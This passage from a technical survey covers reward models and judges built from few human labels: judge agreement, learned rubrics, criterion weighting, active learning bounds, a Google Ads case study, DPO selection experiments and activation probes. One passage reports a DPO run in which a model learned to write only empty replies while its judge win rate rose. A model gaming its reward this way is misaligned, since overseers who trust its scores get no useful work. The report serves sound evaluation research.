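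### Agreement among models is not agreement with people

Model judges can be consistent on one part of an answer and inconsistent on another. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) paired each of 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia, with six sets of passages, three of which lacked the passage needed to answer. Four models wrote 2,400 responses, and four other models judged them. The judges first recorded whether each response attempted an answer, declined or was unusable, then labelled the 1,139 attempted answers on three further dimensions.

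| Dimension | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model answer? | 99.9% | 50.1% | 0.998 |
| Is the answer faithful to the passages? | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |
| Is it correct? | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |
| Is it complete? | 91.5% | 69.4% | 0.722 |

Kappa for faithfulness is low even though agreement was 84.3%, because 86% of the labels were "fully supported", which makes chance agreement high. The judges often disagreed about which answers had a problem, and a reward for faithfulness has to identify those answers.

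The researchers turned the labels into 1,220 preference pairs by comparing responses on each dimension in order, starting with whether the model had answered. When they rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner. That figure mostly reflects the easy dimension, which decided 957 of the pairs. Of those, 99.8% kept the same winner, so only about 62% of the other 263 did. Few of the 263 reversed, so most of those that lost their original winner presumably became ties.

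None of these figures involves a person, and models can agree with each other because they make the same mistake. In the test by Leung and colleagues, 79% of the sources were relevant according to the human-reviewed labels, but the eight judges accepted between 43% and 72%. Comparing the judges with each other could not have revealed that they were all stricter than the labels. On the disputed citations, the six models that had proposed labels matched the person's decision on 38% to 85% of the relevance questions and 43% to 67% of the support questions.

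Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that legal experts still need to check their labels. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, did compare its judge with an expert, and their average kappa was 0.82. The benchmark checks separately whether a cited law or case exists, whether the report represents it faithfully and whether it applies. Agreement with an expert is much better evidence than agreement among models, although here it mainly depends on one expert's reading.

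### Writing a rubric for each question

Unlike the citation checks, which are the same for every answer, the criteria for a good research report depend on the question. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 pairs of reports. At least three experts compared each pair, and the majority decided which report was better. The researchers held out a tenth of the pairs to measure how often automated scores agreed with the majority.

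| Method | Same choice as the experts |
|---|---|
| General rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 compares the reports without a rubric | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 writes a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| A smaller model, trained on the experts' choices, writes the rubric | 65.7% |

With about 565 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. The general rubric did no better than chance, and GPT-5 did not judge measurably better with its own rubrics than without them. The pairs were hard because the researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling. But a very good scorer could exceed it, because the majority vote of three experts is more consistent than a single expert's judgement.

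The choice of rubric also mattered when the researchers used the scores as a reward. One research system scored 41.8 on a separate benchmark before training. It scored 42.9 after training with the general rubric, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 with the learned rubrics. Model judges also produced these benchmark scores.

People still write much better rubrics than an untrained model does. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each prompt, two annotators independently listed essential yes/no requirements without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the lists. Most final rubrics have four to six items. The table shows how often a judge picked the better answer.

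| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Even a small part of a human rubric helped. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time with two randomly chosen human items, and 58.0% of the time with a full rubric it had written itself. Sampling more model-written rubrics barely changed its accuracy.

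The models' rubrics tended to miss requirements that the prompt only implied. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required asking for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that used a made-up rate of 3%. Across five ways of generating rubrics, the models' rubrics included between 26% and 54% of the human items, and most of the models' own items didn't match any human item.

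A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 difficult pairs of answers. It chose correctly on 55.6% without a rubric and on 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the prompt alone. Showing it sample answers before it wrote the rubrics raised accuracy to 66.8%. The researchers then had it split any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers met, since such a criterion does little to distinguish between answers. They also discarded duplicates and criteria that favoured a weaker model's answers. The average rubric grew from about 7 items to 20, and accuracy rose to between 70.0% and 73.3%, depending on how the items were weighted.

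Human rubrics for other questions can also help. In *RubricRAG* (2026), models wrote rubrics closer to the human ones when given human rubrics for similar questions.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, came close to human rubrics without anyone writing one for each prompt. They started from about 36,600 existing preference pairs and asked a model which criterion separated the preferred answer in each pair from the rejected one. The results went into a shared bank of about 1,000 criteria. A small network learned which criteria suit which prompts, and the researchers added new ones for the pairs that the bank still got wrong or only barely right. For a new prompt, the system picks six criteria. On RubricBench it chose the better answer 82.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% for human rubrics and 59.0% for rubrics that the same judge wrote itself. (A later section covers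 how few labels this kind of learning needs.)

The learned criteria and the human rubric had similar totals, but on 26.8% of the pairs only one of them was right. In one pair, the user wanted a self-introduction polished for a graduate school application. The learned criteria ranked a neat list of suggestions above an answer that had rewritten the text, because none of them checked whether the answer had done the task. On three broader benchmarks, where superficial features mislead judges less often, the system averaged 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge without any rubric.

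### Judges that run programs

Even with the right criterion, a judge that only reads the answer may apply it wrongly. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, October 2026) describes a judge that can write and run short programs. One test prompt asked for advice on choosing a college, in a reply containing the letter p at least 15 times. One reply had 16 p's and the other had 13. The judge counted them with a program and chose the reply with 16 in all six runs. An earlier judge, which had almost the same written rule but only read the replies, chose the one with 13 every time. When the replies were shown in one of the two orders, it wrote that only the reply with 13 had enough p's.

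The benefit is largest for requirements that a program can check. On pairs that test whether answers follow precise instructions, Liu and Wang's best version chose correctly 83.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the best earlier rubric-based judge that only reads the answers. Another judge that runs code reached 83.0%. On ordinary chat, where counting doesn't help a judge decide whether advice is sensible, larger models without tools did better than Liu and Wang's judge, at 95.3% compared with 85.4%.

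Liu and Wang also found that rubrics can get better at predicting preferences while becoming less like the ones experts write. When they rewarded their rubric generator for criteria that picked the preferred answer, its average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but its overlap with expert rubrics for instruction-following prompts fell from 46.3 to 38.1 out of 100. The generator dropped explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added generic ones, such as accuracy. Developers who choose a rubric only by how well it predicts preferences would not notice this loss.

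### Weights between criteria

The simplest way to combine yes/no results is to count them, but counting can give one quality several votes. Suppose five criteria are equally informative and equally noisy, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. A theoretical bound in the paper by Shen and colleagues implies that k such criteria are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, five criteria are worth 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. "Clear", "readable" and "well organised" may add little information to each other, yet in a simple count they outvote "accurate" by three to one.

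Shen and colleagues compared three sets of weights for the same criteria. Equal weights gave 70.0% accuracy on the 350 difficult pairs, weights chosen by a model gave 72.4%, and weights that corrected for correlation gave 73.3%. The three sets ranked in the same order on a larger set of about 10,000 pairs. Weights mattered much more in Sun and colleagues' system, which fell from 82.8% to 64.3% when they gave its selected criteria equal weights.

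Another option is to put some criteria strictly before others. Liu and Wang's judge marks each hard rule 0 or 1 and each softer principle from 0 to 100. The score is

number of hard rules met + (average principle score) / 101

The second term is always below 1, so good style can't compensate for a broken rule. Without such a formula, judges may weigh one against the other. In one RubricBench case, the human rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer lacked it, then chose that answer for its better explanation.

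Putting criteria in a strict order still requires a choice about which matters more. Franzone and colleagues ranked faithfulness above correctness, so a wrong answer that follows the passages ranks above a right answer with a partly unsupported claim. A lawyer who needs to trace every statement to a source might want that order, but someone who only wants to know the law might not. Collecting more labels on faithfulness or correctness would not show which order is right.

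### Political fairness as a checklist

Consider how the same approach would work for the criterion "the reply on a political dispute is fair". For a reply about rent control, a developer might write six checks:

- The reply gives the main argument of rent control's supporters.
- It gives the main argument of the opponents.
- Neither side gets more than 60% of the words.
- A cited source supports every factual claim.
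- The reply uses no term from a list of loaded words.
- It does not recommend a side.

A program can search for the loaded words, and a judge can handle most of the other checks reasonably well. But a reply could pass all six checks after illustrating the supporters' case with one tenant's story and the opponents' case with three economic studies. Many readers would call that slanted. The developer could add a seventh check, that both sides get evidence of similar quality. If the research leans towards one side, though, a reply that passes this check would misrepresent the research. People may therefore disagree about whether the check belongs on the list, whereas the item missing from the savings example was uncontroversial once somebody had pointed it out.

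Raters may also disagree about how to weight the checks. Suppose one reply gives both sides equal space but leaves a false statement by one of them uncorrected. A second reply corrects the statement and therefore spends 65% of its words on that side. Raters could agree on every yes/no answer for both replies and still disagree about which is fairer, because some care more about equal space and others about accuracy. Kappa on the separate checks would be close to 1 and would not measure this disagreement. A developer could fit the weights to judgements of whole replies, but the weights would then depend on who made those judgements.

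Scoring the parts separately also loses information about how they fit together. For example, a reply may contain the phrases supporters "claim" and economists "have found". Each may be accurate on its own, so a judge that sees one sentence at a time would accept both, but a reader of the whole reply would notice the contrast. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their yes/no lists favour what is easy to verify over nuance, and mention creative writing as a case where this matters.

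A developer can test a checklist for such gaps with a small number of labels. The developer finds 50 pairs of replies that get identical results on every check, shows them in random order to two raters who haven't seen the checklist, and asks which reply in each pair is fairer. Raters who chose at random would agree on 32 or more pairs only about 3% of the time. If they agree on that many, they are probably responding to something the checklist omits, and their explanations may help identify it. With enough raters from each political side, the developer can also repeat the pilot's group test. If people agree mainly within their own side, splitting the criterion further is unlikely to produce a score that both sides accept.

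## Choosing which examples people should label

Suppose a developer has 10,000 claims with cited sources and can afford 400 human labels. If the judge already gets most of the claims right, most labels on a random sample will only confirm its verdicts. Active learning uses the model's own outputs to pick the items where a human label is most likely to change the model. In the textbook case, this reduces the number of labels needed from about 100 to seven. In recent tests on preference data, it has often done no better than random selection, and the mathematics behind the textbook case may partly explain why.

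### The procedure

For the citation criterion, a developer might proceed like this:

1. People label 50 claims picked at random.
2. The developer fits a model to the labels, or tunes a judge on them.
3. The model gives every unlabelled claim a probability of being supported.
4. A program picks 50 claims that have probabilities near 50% and differ from each other.
5. People label those 50, and the developer goes back to step 2.
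6. The developer stops when the budget runs out, or when the model no longer improves on a separate random sample.

The sample in step 6 has to be random because the picked claims are harder than ordinary ones, so agreement on them would be a misleading measure of how well the model does in general.

Step 4 combines two ways of picking. Uncertainty-based selection takes the items with probabilities closest to 50%. Used alone, it may pick twenty near-identical claims that all cite the same page. Diversity-based selection represents each item as a list of numbers, with similar items close together, and picks items far from the ones people have already labelled. It covers the whole collection but uses labels on easy items. Many methods therefore mix the two. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) presents one from Google Research that has mathematical guarantees for a combination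 of diversity and usefulness.

In committee-based selection, people label the items on which several models, or several versions of a judge, disagree. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, keep every candidate rule that has done nearly as well as the best one on the labels so far. For each new item, they compute how far apart the candidates' possible losses are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and use that number as the probability of asking a person for a label. If all the candidates make the same prediction, the probability is zero. A labelled item that had a 20% chance of being chosen counts five times in the fitting, because on average four others like it went unlabelled.

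Those weights keep early mistakes from becoming permanent. If the first few labels happen to make a model confident and wrong about claims that cite court rulings, uncertainty-based selection will pick no more claims of that kind, and the mistake will stay. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that some early methods might never reach the best available rule, even with unlimited labels. Their weighted method does reach it, as long as every item keeps some minimum chance of selection.

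A committee doesn't help with mistakes that all its members share. In the citation test by Leung and colleagues, all eight judges were too strict, so a developer who labelled only the sources they disagreed on would have missed the good sources that all eight rejected.

### Finding a cut-off on a line

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses the standard example of how active learning can save labels. Suppose a verifier gives each claim a support score from 0 to 100, and the scores are evenly spread. People accept every claim above some cut-off and reject every claim below it. The developer wants to find the cut-off to within one point.

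With 100 random labels, the labelled scores lie about one point apart on average, so the lowest score that people accepted will be about one point above the true cut-off.

Bisection needs only seven labels. Suppose the true cut-off is 70. People first reject a claim that scores 50, so the cut-off lies between 50 and 100. They then accept a claim that scores 75, which narrows the range to between 50 and 75. The next five claims score 62.5, 68.8, 71.9, 70.3 and 69.5, each the midpoint of the remaining range. After the seventh label, the cut-off lies between 69.5 and 70.3. Each label halves the range, so seven labels narrow it from 100 points to about 0.8 (100 / 2⁷).

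Choosing examples by bisection saves more labels as the required precision increases. Locating the cut-off to within a tenth of a point takes about 1,000 labels with random examples but only ten with bisection. If ε is the target error as a share of the range, random labelling needs about 1/ε labels and bisection needs about log₂(1/ε).

### Mistakes spread evenly and disagreement near the boundary

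Now suppose that every label has a 10% chance of being wrong, whatever the claim's score. A single wrong label sends plain bisection into the wrong half for good, and all seven labels are right only 48% of the time. If five people label each claim and the majority decides, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time, and all seven decisions are right 94% of the time, using 35 labels in total. With seven people per claim, bisection takes 49 labels and succeeds 98% of the time. Random labelling would also need more than its original 100 labels, so bisection keeps most of its saving.

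Raters' disagreement is seldom spread so evenly. Almost everyone will accept a well-supported claim, but people may disagree about one near the cut-off. Suppose the majority's share is 50% at the cut-off and rises by two percentage points for each point of distance from it. Five points away, 60% agree, and about 65 raters are enough to identify the majority view 95% of the time, as calculated earlier. One point away, 52% agree, and the same reliability takes about 1,700 raters. Half a point away, it takes about four times as many as that.

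Bisection picks items closer and closer to the cut-off, and those take the most labels to settle. *Multi-View Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (2010) reports a proof by Castro and Nowak that when labels approach a coin flip at the boundary, the number needed must grow as a power of the required precision. Active learning may still need fewer labels than labelling items chosen at random, but the savings are no longer exponential.

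### A lower bound on labels

Without any assumption about where the noise falls, there is a limit that no method of selection can beat. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved the original version, and Beygelzimer and colleagues strengthened it. For some patterns of noise, the number of labels is at least of the order of

(η / ε)²

The noise rate η is the share of labels that the best available rule gets wrong. The target error ε is how much error above η the developer will accept.

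An example shows where the square comes from. Suppose everybody agrees on 80% of claims. The other 20% are all of one kind, such as claims whose source supports them only by implication, and people accept 52.5% of these and reject 47.5%. The best rule accepts all the disputed claims and is wrong on 47.5% of them, so η is about 10% of all claims. A rule that rejects them all has an error rate one percentage point higher across all claims, so ε is 1%. To choose between the two rules, the developer has to find out whether people accept the disputed claims more often than they reject them. With a split this close, that takes about 1,080 labels for 95% confidence, whichever of the disputed claims people label.

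The formula gives 100 for these values, and requiring 95% confidence accounts for most of the remaining factor of about eleven. Tripling the noise rate multiplies the number of labels needed by nine, while relaxing the target error to 5% divides it by 25. A few hundred labels are therefore plenty when the developer can tolerate an error about as large as the noise, but far too few when the error must be a small fraction of it.

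Active learning still helps in this example. Only one random label in five would land on a disputed claim, so random labelling would take about 5,400 labels to answer the same question. It was long unclear whether active learning always helps. According to *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025), earlier work had shown that it can't in general do much better than random labelling when the noise is unrestricted. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) then proved that the best active method always reduces the term that dominates the label count at high precision, by a factor proportional to the noise rate η. Ignoring constants, the best active method then needs about 10% as many labels as random labelling when the noise rate is 10%, and about 40% as many when it is 40%.

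Labels near the boundary are the hardest to interpret, but placing the boundary precisely often makes little difference. In the cut-off example with growing disagreement, placing the cut-off one point too high changes the verdict on 1% of the claims. People divide almost evenly on those claims, so the chance that a verdict matches a randomly chosen rater falls by only about 0.02 percentage points over the whole collection.

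*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) describes active learners as often "noise-seeking" because they keep requesting labels on items that have no clear answer. Its algorithm may decline to classify an item when the labels are close to a coin flip, which means it needs exponentially fewer labels. A developer can do something similar by hand. If the first few raters split on a reply about rent control, for example, the developer can record the split and stop requesting labels for that reply.

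This matters more for political fairness than for citations. A model cannot learn a single answer for replies that divide people, so its probabilities there stay near 50% and the program keeps picking them. The experiments on Arabic comments showed that models are also poor at telling these replies apart from ones that are merely hard. A developer who selects by uncertainty alone might use most of 400 labels on replies that people will never agree about.

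### The Google Ads case

The best-known claim for active learning with language models comes from Google's work on unsafe advertisements. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how a Google team replaced about 100,000 crowd labels with a few hundred expert ones. The models classify ads rather than supply a reward, but a developer fitting a reward to yes/no labels also has to choose which examples people should label.

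A language model with no special training for the task first labels a very large number of ads, using a description of the unwanted content, such as clickbait. A program then groups similar ads into clusters, handling those labelled "clickbait" and those labelled "benign" separately. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model has given similar ads different labels, which suggests it is uncertain about them. From each overlap, the program picks pairs of ads that are nearest neighbours but have different labels, and sends them to human experts. If there are too many pairs for the experts to review, it favours those that cover more of the collection, to keep the examples diverse.

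The team splits the expert labels at random into one set for fine-tuning the model and another for testing it. The next round starts with the improved model. The rounds end when the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with each other, or when it stops improving.

Krause and Chang tested this on two tasks with two small models from the Gemini Nano family. Every model stopped improving after six rounds on the simpler task and five on the harder one, without reaching the experts' level. The agreement figures in the table are kappas.

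| | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd labels for training | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Expert-labelled examples for training | 450 | 250 |
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Same model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
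| Same model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The smaller model did about equally well with either kind of training data, which still saves many labels. The larger model improved by 0.20 on the simpler task and 0.15 on the harder one. The gain on the harder task is less certain because the experts labelled only about 150 test examples for it. If the team compared the models on those examples, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.08.

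The figure of 10,000 in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, which Krause and Chang say use up to four orders of magnitude less data at the same or better quality. They give no label counts, model sizes or kappas for those systems. In these experiments, the number of training examples fell by a factor of only 222 on one task and 400 on the other. Pairs of experts rated each example, so 450 examples required at least 900 judgements, plus more for the test set.

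### Selection or better raters?

Krause and Chang changed several things at once. The experts replaced the crowd, the program picked confusable ads, and the share of unwanted ads in the training data rose from about 5% to about 40%. They didn't train a model on randomly picked ads with expert labels, or on the selected ads with crowd labels, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

Better raters probably account for a good part of the gain. The crowd's labels on the harder task had a kappa of only 0.41 with the experts', and a model that learned the crowd's standard perfectly would agree with the experts no better than that. Krause and Chang report that the experts' kappa has to be above 0.8 before the method reliably beats crowd labels. But the crowd's kappa comes from the selected ads, which are unusually hard, so the crowd may have done better on ordinary ones.

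The share of unwanted ads matters too. Fewer than 1% of the ads in Google's traffic are clickbait, so experts who labelled 450 at random would find at most four or five clickbait ads. To find 180, the number in a set of 450 that is 40% clickbait, they would have to label at least 18,000. A much simpler method, sending experts more of the ads that the untrained model has flagged, might have provided much of that benefit. Counting only unwanted ads, the reduction on the simpler task was from roughly 5,000 in the crowd data to 180, a factor of 28.

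The test may also have favoured the models trained on expert labels, because their test ads were selected the same way as their training ads and had the same high share of unwanted content. If the models trained on crowd labels were also tested on those ads, they were trained on a set with 5% unwanted ads and tested on one with 40%, and probably classified too many ads as benign.

One more experiment could have separated most of these effects. Experts would label another 450 ads, picked at random from those the untrained model had called clickbait and those it had called benign, and mixed so that about 40% were unwanted. If a model trained on these ads reached a kappa of 0.56 on the same test ads, choosing confusable pairs would have added nothing. If it stayed near 0.36, neither expert labels nor a better balance would explain the gain.

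### Tests on preference data

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared selected and random examples directly in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge labels pairs of them, and training makes the preferred answers more likely without a separate reward model. The models learned from either random pairs or the same number of pairs picked by an active selection method. The judges were all models, including GPT-5-mini and three reward models.

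In the harmlessness experiments, three models were each trained with four judges. Active and random selection each had the higher win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, in six of the twelve comparisons. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection won all three, by as much as 0.851 to 0.664. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's own answers already make informative pairs, so a random choice among them is hard to improve on.

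The active method did help in some fragile cases. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs with a safety reward model as the judge, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points over three runs. The standard deviation was 15.9 points, so one run probably collapsed while the others did not. With active selection, average accuracy barely changed. In one collapse with this model and judge, the model ended up writing only empty replies while its win rate rose above 0.70, so the run would have looked successful to a developer who checked only the judge's scores.

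Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, and it may not have been a good one. It first picked the prompts for which the model's answers were least predictable, then, among their answers, the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. This gap measures how much more training has raised the likelihood of one answer than of the other. *ActiveDPO* (2025) explains why a large gap can be a poor basis for choosing pairs to label. Early in training, the implicit reward is inaccurate and some large gaps favor the wrong answer, so labels on those pairs correct it. Later, the reward usually ranks such pairs correctly, so more labels on them improve it little.

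*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead uses the gap to identify difficult pairs. It reports that this produced better reward models and DPO training than other selection methods on four preference datasets. This is good evidence that some pairs are more useful for training than others. However, the method selects from pairs that already have labels, so it reduces training but not human labelling.

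The value of a label can also depend on the model. *ActiveDPO* trained two language models on each of three selected sets of preference data, found that the choice of model had a substantial effect, and concluded that developers should consider the model when selecting data. Labels chosen to suit the current judge may be less useful for a later one, while a random sample doesn't depend on the judge. *ActiveDPO* also notes that different selection methods should perform about equally on very noisy data, as the lower bound would suggest.

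In tests by Oh and colleagues, a round of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active method and 9 seconds with random pairs. The extra time, about three minutes on one processor, is hard to justify when a model supplies labels for under a cent each. It is worthwhile when people supply them at a dollar or more each, provided that the selected labels are more useful.

A developer can test whether selecting examples helps for a given criterion. With 400 training labels, for example, people label 200 random items and 200 selected ones. The developer fits or tunes the reward separately on each set and compares the two versions on the same random test sample. The final version can use all 400 labels.

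### Choosing the raters as well

For a subjective criterion, a developer also has to decide who labels each item. If 12 people could each label 1,000 replies for political fairness, there are 12,000 possible labels, and a developer who can collect only 400 gets one in thirty. If a program chooses the replies but not who labels them, most of the labels on rent control may by chance come from people on one political side.

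*Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) tested active learning methods that choose both the item and who labels it. On the DICES chatbot conversations, which have a large pool of raters, these methods reached about the same performance as random selection, and reached it faster than active learning that chose only the items. On a hate speech dataset, they did better than random selection when disagreement was high. The benefit was clearest with many raters and polarised opinions, conditions a developer should expect when labelling for political fairness. Who labels an item makes little difference when there are only three raters and they mostly agree.

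## Building the reward from a few hundred labels

Training an ordinary reward model takes tens of thousands of preference pairs. Developers need far fewer if they train a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, derive a written rubric from the labels, or have a model label more examples and train on those. All three methods depend on what the language model learned before the labelling.

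### Why a pretrained model needs few labels

To predict text well, a language model has to represent many qualities of a passage, such as its tone and whether its argument is coherent, because they affect which words come next. Preference labels can identify which of these qualities make an answer good, something pretraining doesn't determine. Choosing among qualities the model already represents takes much less information than learning one from scratch.

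Suppose a model represents 1,000 qualities. One of them matches people's choices on 70% of preference pairs, and the other 999 do no better than a coin toss. With 200 labelled pairs, the right quality will match about 140 and the best of the others will match about 123 by chance, so the developer will identify the right one about 99% of the time. With only 50 pairs, at least one of the others will usually do as well as the right one by chance. With a million qualities, about 330 pairs would be enough, because the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

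Real preferences combine several overlapping qualities, so the numbers will differ in practice. If no combination of the model's qualities matches the raters' judgement, collecting more labels will only help find the best of a poor set of combinations.

### Fitting a probe to 500 preference pairs

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, fitted a classifier directly to a model's internal representations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. The researchers took the activations at the end of each answer, from layers near the middle of the model, and fitted a linear probe to them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

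score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe moves the scores of preferred answers towards 1 and those of rejected answers towards 0. For a new pair, the answer with the higher score counts as the preferred one. Fitting the probe to 500 pairs took under a minute.

The activations of preferred and rejected answers overlapped heavily but had different averages, even in models without preference training. The difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels. They also ruled out memorisation of the labels by testing Llama 2, which Meta released four months before the preference dataset Nectar. A probe on the model chose the preferred answer in 78% of Nectar's pairs.

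The table compares the probe with two alternatives on three datasets. One is a classifier that Galatolo and Beloucif made by fine-tuning the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, on the same 500 labels. The other is asking a model directly which answer is better.

| Method | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, range over three models | 57.7–61.5% | 75.3–79.0% | 60.2–62.6% |
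| Fine-tuned classifier (0.6 billion parameters) | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
| Small judge (0.6 billion parameters) | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Large judge (14 billion parameters) | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |

People labelled HH-RLHF, GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and Nectar comes from a project on training with AI feedback. The large judge matched 90% of Nectar's labels but did no better than chance on HH-RLHF's human labels, so a developer who had tested it only on Nectar would have overrated it.

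The probe's accuracy of 57% to 62% on HH-RLHF is nearly as good as a second person's, since people agree with each other on only about 63% of that dataset. Galatolo and Beloucif treat 63% as a ceiling, which may be too low. If every pair divided people to the same degree, 63% agreement would mean that about 75% of them made the more popular choice (0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63). A perfect predictor of the popular choice would then match a single person's label about 75% of the time. The ceiling would be 63% only if people were unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs and split evenly on the rest.

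### What 50,000 extra labels are worth

Galatolo and Beloucif then used the probe to label 50,000 more pairs from HH-RLHF and trained language models on them with DPO. In the equal-budget test, they compared each of these models with one trained directly on the 500 human-labelled pairs. They repeated the test with more human labels for the directly trained model, but kept the probe's at 500. A model judge compared the answers to 500 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the model trained on the probe's labels won minus the percentage it lost.

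| Model | 500 human labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | +18.4 | +6.0 | −21.0 | −21.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.4 | −6.4 | −26.4 | −39.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11.0 | +6.0 | −17.6 | −35.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3.4 | +6.0 | −13.0 | −32.0 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −2.8 | +2.2 | −32.2 | −46.8 |

Each difference has a margin of error of roughly seven points, so at equal budgets the probe clearly helped two of the five models and made no measurable difference to the others. Galatolo and Beloucif put the point where direct training on human labels becomes better at between 1,000 and 2,500 labels. For Gemma 3 4B, that point may have come earlier.

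By this measure, the probe made 500 human labels worth two to five times as many, although it had produced a hundred times as many labels. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If a probe reproduces the human label with probability a, and its errors are random, then N probe labels carry about as much information as

N × (2a − 1)²

human labels. With N = 50,000 and a = 0.6, that is 2,000. The close match is partly luck, because a probe's errors aren't random. It applies the same rule to every pair, so its mistakes don't average out, and using it on 500,000 pairs would not make it ten times as useful.

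The researchers also compared the probe with the full set of 50,000 human labels. With DPO, the models trained on human labels won 61% to 67% of the comparisons against the probe-trained models and lost 17% to 34%. Four people compared a sample of answers from two of the models and also preferred the human-label versions, by about three to one. In the human comparison, one probe-trained model beat a DPO model trained on random labels by 42% to 28%, and the other tied.

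The results from training with IPO, a variant of DPO designed to overfit less, are poor evidence that 500 labels can replace 50,000, even though they look much better for the probe. On HH-RLHF, three of the five probe-trained models beat their counterparts trained on 50,000 human labels. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on random labels beat the probe-trained ones in all ten comparisons, which could hardly have happened if label quality had decided the outcome.

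A developer who trains on probe labels should at least allow for their errors. Label smoothing does this by treating every label as possibly wrong. With smoothing, the smallest model lost 33% of comparisons against the version with 50,000 human labels, down from 63%, mostly because losses became ties.

### Preferences that alignment training blurs

After preference training, models usually separated preferred answers from rejected ones more sharply, and the distance between the averages grew by up to 40%. The exception was PRISM, a dataset that records the preferences and backgrounds of people from many countries. Galatolo and Beloucif grouped its conversations by the raters' location and age. Preferred and rejected answers had distinct averages in the pretrained models, as in the other datasets, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the versions that the models' developers had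 aligned.

The researchers conclude that a model aligned to one population's preferences is a poor judge of another's. The distance between two averages is indirect evidence, since a probe might still find the preference in another combination of activations. But the risk is serious for a criterion such as political fairness, because the ready-made chat models that developers use as judges have all had alignment training. To check for this, a developer can fit one probe to the pretrained model and another to the aligned one, then compare them on held-out labels from each group of raters.

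Galatolo and Beloucif also used 500 labels from people aged 18 to 24 in Africa to label all of PRISM, about 27,000 pairs. In six of eight settings, models trained on these new labels wrote answers closer to the group's preferred answers than models trained on all of the group's own labels did. Most of the gains were small. A program measured closeness by comparing numerical representations of the texts, and nobody from the group judged the answers.

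### Learning a rubric from preference pairs

A probe's weights are hard to interpret. A rubric learned from the same labels is easier to inspect, and the developer can edit it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, presented a method called Auto-Rubric that needed only 70 preference pairs:

1. A language model reads a labelled pair and writes criteria that would explain why people preferred one answer.
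2. A judge applies the criteria to the same pair. If it chooses the wrong answer, the model revises them.
3. After every ten pairs, a program keeps the criteria that differ most from each other and discards near-duplicates.
4. The process stops when new pairs no longer add anything different. The model then groups the remaining criteria, about 60 in this case, under five headings.

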